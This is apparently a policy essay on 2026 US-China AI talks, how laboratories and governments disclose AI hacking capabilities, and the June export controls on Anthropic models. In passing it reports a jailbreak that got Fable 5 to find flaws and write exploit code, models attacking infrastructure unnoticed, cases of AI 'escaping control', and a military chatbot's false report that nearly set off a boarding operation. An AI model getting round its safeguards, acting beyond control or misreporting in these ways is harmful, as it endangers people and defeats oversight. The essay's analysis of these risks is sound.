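No nuclear state would let a rival search its command system for intrusions, and the rival could not prove that it had no access. The only practical check is for each side to search its own networks, so the strength of the pledge depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that secret access is worth 10 to an intruder and that the victim has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The penalty for discovery must then exceed 100 to make the intrusion not worthwhile. If AI raises the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over 20 is enough. Better defensive models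 could therefore make the pledge more believable.

Two states that agreed to put some military systems off limits to cyberattack would still have to decide which ones. Sensors and data centres often serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and a list of protected ones would show an enemy where to look. A third state could also plant code to make one party appear to have cheated.

Domestic oversight might provide a partial check without foreign inspectors. Patell and Guest note that an American president must normally inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but can limit the notice to eight senior members or delay it. They suggest tightening these exceptions, so that a president who wanted to break a promise would have to tell more people. A foreign government might still doubt that members of Congress would object, or that it would learn of their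 objections.

### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

The United States and China announced none of these measures in 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the subject came up again in trade negotiations in New York in September. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington.

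A White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced afterwards that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. They had also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. China's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel, and adds that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

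The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese release still uses the term artificial intelligence.

Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary, described the incident channel between China and the United States as still a concept. The two countries had not agreed on who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, or whether one side may set the threshold for reporting incidents. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept chip export controls off the agenda.

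Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention guardrails or military AI.

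The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

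By Patell and Guest's standards, nearly all of this is cheap talk. A president's public promise can bind the government, but only if outsiders can tell when the government has broken it. Bessent's promise is too vague for that, since even a person who approves a list of targets in seconds counts as "involved". Other American actions worked against reassurance. Washington tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

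The incident channel could still be useful if an American model broke into a Chinese network by accident. If China had already found the intrusion, a call saying it was unintended would prove little, since a government caught attacking would say the same. A call made before China noticed would be much better evidence of an accident, because an attacker has no reason to report an intrusion that is still secret. The caller could also hand over the model's logs and explain how to remove the model.

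### Whether alarm over cyber models led to the talks

The dates are consistent with the idea that Mythos may have helped bring the governments together. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails a month after Anthropic's announcement, the press reported Beijing's anxiety in August, and the head of the Ministry of State Security published his warning in the weeks before the September summit. After the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Misuse could include hacking, but also fraud and much else.

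Huxiu gives more weight to an error by an American military chatbot. In the spring, intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used it to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN revealed this on 18 September, citing four sources, and the trade negotiators met two days later. The case shows why a channel might help. But neither government has connected the error to the talks, and Huxiu's argument rests on the order of events, as does the argument for Mythos.

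Other accidents did involve hacking. Kartashov (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, discussed the agreement alongside a series of cases in which American models had attacked digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and their developers had been slow to find out. Huxiu cites the British organisation CLTR, which counted 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August, including 306 in July. Unlike Mythos, which mainly frightened the government that didn't have it, accidents like these frighten both governments.

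Ordinary diplomacy may explain as much as any of these. AI was one of eight subjects in China's list of results, along with tariffs, drugs and giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. Each leader was due to host the other again before the end of the year and had reason to want something to announce. The two governments had already reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in 2024, well before Mythos existed.

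Huxiu also argues that the two countries' models have become almost equal. On a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of comparisons. Near-equals may find it easier to negotiate, since neither can expect to win outright. But the ranking measures how much people like the models' answers rather than their cyber capability. The American model was also Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had far surpassed at writing exploits.

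Concern about accidents explains the terms of the agreements better than fear of Mythos does. Fear of Mythos might have led to terms that included access for Chinese defenders or some limit on intelligence agencies' use of AI. Instead, the two sides agreed to discuss risks, report incidents and keep humans in control. Beijing may have asked for more and failed to get it, so alarm over Mythos could have helped put AI on the agenda without affecting what the governments agreed.

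## What laboratories and governments should publish

The summits of 2026 set no rules on what an AI company may announce. Anthropic decided for itself what to reveal about Mythos Preview in April. In June the US government objected to the release of two later models and improvised a response. A rival can draw conclusions from what a company chooses to reveal and from how a government responds to a release.

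### Four ways to handle a dangerous finding

A laboratory that discovers that its model can write serious exploits has four broad options. It can publish everything, announce the capability while holding back the details, report in confidence to governments and defenders, or stay silent. What each audience learns, and when, differs as follows:

| Policy | Defenders | Public and legislators | Allied governments | Rival governments |
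|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publicity | Every flaw at once, mostly before a patch exists | The capability and the evidence, at once | The same as the public | The capability, flaws and methods, at once |
| Announcement with details held back | Partners get the flaws early; others get a warning at once and details after each patch | The capability at once, most of the evidence months later | A warning at once, and more if they have access to the model | The capability at once, the patched flaws later |
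| Confidential reports | Chosen agencies and software makers learn early; others see only the patches | Little until a leak or an official release | Whatever the informed government passes on | Nothing at first, except through spies, leaks or an unusual run of patches |
| Silence | Nothing until an attack or another laboratory's announcement | The same as defenders | The same as defenders | Nothing, except through spies or leaks |

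In April Anthropic combined the two middle policies. It briefed the Department of Commerce and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, before telling the public (Krishnan 2026, *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*). Full publicity was hard to defend because attackers could have used the unpatched flaws immediately.

A hypothetical example illustrates the choice among the other three. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in 12 months, and an organisation needs eight months to repair its systems. If the laboratory stays silent, every organisation starts repairs when the attacks begin and remains vulnerable for eight months. If confidential reports reach a quarter of organisations early enough for them to finish repairs before the attacks, the average period of vulnerability falls to 0.75 × 8 = 6 months.

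A public announcement makes competitors hurry, so attackers have the model after nine months. If 60 per cent of organisations act on the announcement at once, they finish before the attacks begin. The other 40 per cent are exposed for eight months, so the average exposure across all organisations is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 months. If only 10 per cent act at once, the average is 7.2 months, and the attacks still start earlier than they would have without the announcement. Publicity is therefore worthwhile only if it prompts many more organisations to act than a confidential report could reach.

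### Reasons to tell the public

Most organisations that have to install patches are not on any confidential notification list. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford good defences, or that run old systems for which no patches exist. A public warning reaches them but does not give them money or staff. Krishnan found in April that the government had announced no way for a town's water authority or a regional hospital network to have a model like Mythos scan its systems. Public warnings are most useful to organisations that have the means to act but have not made security a priority.

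Legislators also need evidence. In 2024, Congressman Ted Lieu told Politico that fear of advanced models was not enough to justify a law, and that a law had to start from a specific danger it was meant to prevent. A confidential report to an agency does not help a member of Congress argue for a law in public or help voters judge whether it is needed.

Secrets also leak, and in April Anthropic could not have counted on keeping its Mythos model secret for long. According to Krishnan, the company accidentally exposed Mythos in a publicly accessible data cache before it was ready to announce the model. Goldstein adds in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that Anthropic put 512,000 lines of its own code on the internet by mistake on 31 March. Just Security reports that at least one group later gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. A foreign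 intelligence service that looks for leaks may also find them sooner than a hospital does, so failed secrecy can leave defenders knowing less than attackers.

Secrecy can also look like preparation for an attack. If Chinese intelligence learned that an American laboratory had given the NSA a powerful hacking model and told nobody else, it would struggle to find a peaceful explanation. A laboratory that announces its model and releases patches offers such an explanation, but only for the uses it discloses. Anthropic publicly named companies that were using Mythos Preview to repair software but did not name the NSA, whose access journalists then revealed.

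### Attention hazards

One of the main arguments against publicity is that drawing attention to a powerful idea can increase risk, even if the idea is already public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an "attention hazard" in a 2011 paper on information hazards. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for one that works well, and a warning about a particular method shortens the search.

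A foreign laboratory has a similar problem when it divides its computing time among coding, mathematics, biology and many other skills. The Mythos announcement revealed that exploit writing was worth some of that time. The risk of giving China the idea was probably modest, because Chinese institutions had been holding automated hacking contests since 2017. The risk was greater with criminal groups and smaller states that had not considered building or stealing an exploit-writing tool.

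The hazard also shrinks with repetition. By December, AISI had published results for several models that surpassed Mythos Preview, so a rival would learn little about where to look from one more high score. It might still learn a great deal from a new detail, such as the kind of training that produced the skill or a class of flaw that nobody else had thought to search for.

Some passages in an announcement can provoke a rival without helping anyone patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic's list of hostile states and its call for a "decisive lead" in AI were statements about foreign policy. Krishnan's account of the briefings mentions Commerce and CISA but not the State Department, and there is no public evidence that any official approved the wording. If Chinese readers thought the statements came from the US government, they received a message that Washington may not have chosen to send.

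### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in an interview with the publication Core Memory, which Ding cites. The charge combines two accusations, that Anthropic exaggerated the danger and that it wanted to profit from alarm.

The first has not held up well. AISI's tests confirmed an unusual advance, though on weakly defended networks, and OpenAI later restricted its own cyber models. On 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with the government. OpenAI may have come to share Anthropic's worry or noticed that restricted models attract attention, but either way it behaved much as Anthropic had.

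The second accusation is harder to dismiss. By mid-June Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, and a reputation for having the most powerful model would help it sell them. But Anthropic also gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, committed $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, though, and they introduced large companies to its product.

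Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for general release. As Just Security quotes it, the company hoped to deploy "Mythos-class models" at scale after developing safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". Two months later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same underlying model, to a small number of Glasswing partners. A sceptic could take the short delay as evidence that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated the danger. Anthropic answers that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams, and that it deliberately blocked many harmless requests in order to catch the harmful ones.

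When a laboratory has a commercial motive for issuing a warning, readers have good reason to wait for an outside test, and the laboratory has good reason to arrange one before it makes its claim. The motive does not show that the warning is false, because an accurate warning can also be profitable.

### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker in private and publish after the patch. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a similar procedure for what an AI model can do. They developed it through interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and universities. It has three roles:

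1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, a contractor that tests its models, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
2. A coordinator, preferably an office within the US government, receives the report, judges how serious it is and passes it on.
3. Defenders act on it. They include the agency responsible for the particular risk, other AI companies, and organisations such as cloud providers.

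Evidence that a model has a dual-use capability triggers a report. The term means high performance on tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. O'Brien and colleagues took this definition from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which explicitly includes the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The definition sets no test score at which a report becomes due, and many of the experts complained that such definitions were too vague. A company worried about liability might flood the coordinator with trivial findings, while one unsure of its legal protection might report nothing.

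In one hypothetical scenario, which resembles the Mythos case, a company finds partway through training that its model can exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the result, and government and industry then use the same capability to strengthen the infrastructure. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the information becomes public.

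O'Brien and colleagues state that this works only if adversaries don't know that the capability exists or cannot get a system that has it. Anthropic gave up the first condition in April and relied on the second, which it expected to last six to 18 months, according to Krishnan. Confidential reporting preserves both conditions for longer. It may also make later publicity safer, since rivals in Ding's model react to far fewer public warnings when laboratories also have a confidential channel.

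Foreign governments have reason to distrust the proposal, because it gives early knowledge of an offensive capability to American agencies, some of which break into foreign networks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the US government could send a credible signal that it does not intend to turn a reported capability into a weapon. They cite as a precedent the annual reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention submit about their advanced laboratories. Reassuring other governments about a hacking model is harder, because an agency can use the same copy for both defence and intrusion.

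### What Washington adopted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order does not cite O'Brien and colleagues, but it sets up something similar to parts of their scheme.

It told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and sets priorities for distributing patches. The coordinator in the 2024 proposal would instead handle reports about models.

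For models, Trump ordered a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework. The director of the NSA decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for that decision and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order creates no duty to report, and it bars the use of this part to set up a licensing scheme. It also does not mention a route for independent researchers, who were among the finders in the 2024 proposal.

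The government has kept the framework secret. According to The Next Web, the White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline, but would not describe the framework's contents. The next day officials reviewed a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret in September. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI's decision to give AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it does not prevent all such sharing.

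A classified benchmark hides scores from rivals, but it also gives them a reason to be suspicious. In August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials in Beijing can read that the NSA, which is reportedly searching for weak points in Chinese infrastructure, also uses a secret test to decide which American models are best at hacking. A civilian agency could have run the same test and caused less alarm abroad, though it might have had less expertise.

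### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department stopped it from supplying them to foreigners. The controls applied to these two models and not to Mythos Preview, the subject of the April announcement. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) set out the sequence in a letter to the administration on 3 August:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
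| 12 June | The Commerce Department directs Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States |
| 26 June | The department lets a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |

The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier notice of a national security threat.

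Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the letter on the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters journalists who saw a copy. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

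Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

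The legal basis for the directive was unusual. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised for years that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 18 June four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), including Lieu, requested the technical evaluations behind the department's decision and asked whether models still on sale had the same capability.

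On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter he wrote four days later, which said a licence was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) later described the restriction as "partially reversed", but the senators' letter and Anthropic agree with Lutnick that the controls had ended. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July but was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5.

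### What the controls disclosed

The department never published the June directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objected that private orders of this kind leave industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat. Foreign governments also have to guess. An observer in Beijing could see that Washington had cut off worldwide access to a commercial product overnight and had named Chinese military intelligence as a reason, but could not see the technical evidence. To that observer, the model might have seemed far more dangerous than Anthropic's later comparison suggests.

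Lutnick's public explanation did not help. When he announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He may have meant only that the safeguards now worked, but a foreign customer could just as easily read it as confirmation that the model served the American state. Chinese military researchers had concluded the same about DeepMind's systems years earlier.

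The controls may also have helped the competitors they were supposed to hold back. The senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the suspension. They feared that companies and governments would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. With a public standard, even a strict one, customers would have known what to expect, and rivals would have known that the government was reacting to a particular fault.

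### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, while the controls were still in force, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six officials wrote that advanced AI would fundamentally change attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

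The officials asked company boards to cut unnecessary internet connections, install patches faster, deal with software that its makers no longer support, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. They named no model, company or hostile state, and gave no test results.

Unlike Anthropic's announcement, the statement gave foreign laboratories no score to beat, and a hospital administrator could act on it without knowing what Mythos was. But it offered a sceptical board no evidence for its claim about months, so its persuasiveness depended on readers' trust in the agencies and what they already knew from April. It probably would have persuaded fewer people if no laboratory had published anything.

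Some foreign readers may have worried more about who signed the document than about what it said. Most of the agencies belong to or work within organisations that also gather signals intelligence, so a rival could read their forecast about offensive AI as a description of what they plan to do themselves. The advice itself is evidence against that reading, because a foreign organisation that follows it and patches its systems makes them harder for the NSA to enter.

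### Who should decide

A private company made the announcement that Beijing discussed for months. According to Just Security, European officials, who had little access to Mythos, asked why an American firm was making decisions that affected their national security. Goldstein writes that the leading AI companies operate "beyond the authority and generally without the partnership of government". The June controls showed that officials can use that authority when they choose to, but not that they have a good procedure for doing so.

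Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State and Defense departments help review ordinary licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal approval. Executive Order 14409 also does not give the State Department a named role in assessing models. The officials best placed to judge how Beijing would react therefore had no guaranteed say in either process.

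Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. A company that can lose its market overnight may not feel free to refuse, whatever the order says about licensing. Anthropic and the senators want Congress to set public rules instead. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. When asked about rulemaking, Kessler said that more regulation did not equal more national security.

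Controlling the release of a model is different from controlling what is said about it. American courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance, which has practical benefits. With that power, officials might suppress an embarrassing result or delay news of a flaw that an intelligence agency wants to keep using. If the government approved every announcement, a rival would also be right to read each one as an official message. But a company does not know what its government is negotiating, and cannot privately tell a foreign ministry how to interpret the news.

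A sensible compromise would leave the decision with the laboratory but require it to notify a civilian office that includes diplomats before publishing. The office could correct claims about foreign states, ask for more time to patch, and prepare a message to governments likely to be alarmed. The 30 days in the executive order would be long enough. Anthropic has already promised to show the US government its threat reports before publishing them, but its promise does not mention diplomats. Diplomatic review matters most for these reports because they accuse foreign states of hacking.

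Britain's practice offers a model for dividing the work. A laboratory supplies the system, AISI tests it and publishes the results with their limits, and the NCSC tells organisations what to do. The body that reports on a system's capability therefore neither built the system nor sells defences against it. The arrangement still depends on companies agreeing to take part.

### Judging a disclosure by its contents

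A laboratory can publish some parts of an announcement and withhold others. The parts differ in how much they help defenders and how much they worry rivals.

| Content | Help to defenders | Effect on a rival's fears |
|---|---|---|
| Patched flaws | High, once owners can install the patch | Low, because the rival can install it too |
| Limits of the test | High, because they show which defences still matter | Usually calming |
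| Benchmark scores | Moderate, mainly in arguing for money and urgency | Moderate, and higher for a sudden jump |
| Methods | High for a few skilled teams, low for most owners | High, because they make imitation easier |
| Government customers | Low | High when the customer is an intelligence agency |

Patched flaws that a model found are the best material for a public demonstration. They prove that the model can do something real, as the OpenBSD case did, and publishing them deprives everyone, including the publisher, of a way to attack. The laboratory still has to give users time to install the patch before publishing the details. Flaws in software used around the world are better examples than flaws in a rival's own systems, because publishing the latter would reveal that somebody had been searching those systems.

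Laboratories and governments should publish the limits of a test as prominently as its result. The bare statement that a model took over a company network frightens a foreign ministry and gives a network manager little useful information. If the report adds that nobody was responding to the alarms, the manager has a reason to hire someone to do so, and the ministry has a reason not to assume that its own actively defended networks are vulnerable. Publishing the limits also shows attackers which defences to avoid, but this drawback is small because most attackers already know that an alert security team is an obstacle.

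Whether to publish benchmark scores is harder to decide. Without them, defenders have only vague descriptions of what a model can do, and legislators cannot tell a steady trend from a sudden jump. But a precise score also gives a competitor a target to measure its progress against. An evaluator could publish a broad result, such as whether the model completed an attack and roughly what it cost, and share the task-by-task record with vetted defenders. Regular publication would also help, since a rival that sees results every few months is less likely to mistake one of them for a threat timed to a crisis.

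Methods should go first to people who can use them to repair software. A bank's security team may need to know how a model combined two small flaws into a serious attack, but neither the team nor the public needs the training recipe that made the model good at this. Once several laboratories have the same method, withholding it provides little protection and mainly hurts defenders who lack their own model.

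The reasons for and against disclosure conflict most sharply when the customer is a government. Knowing that the NSA uses Mythos does not help anyone patch a server, and it gives a rival evidence of hostile intent. But voters have a claim to know what their government does with such a model, and the events of April to August suggest that the news will come out anyway, through unnamed sources and under headlines that give the worst interpretation. The government could disclose the general purposes its agencies may use these models for, and the rules that apply, without listing operations. That disclosure should come from the government because Anthropic can describe what it has sold but cannot promise how the NSA will use it.
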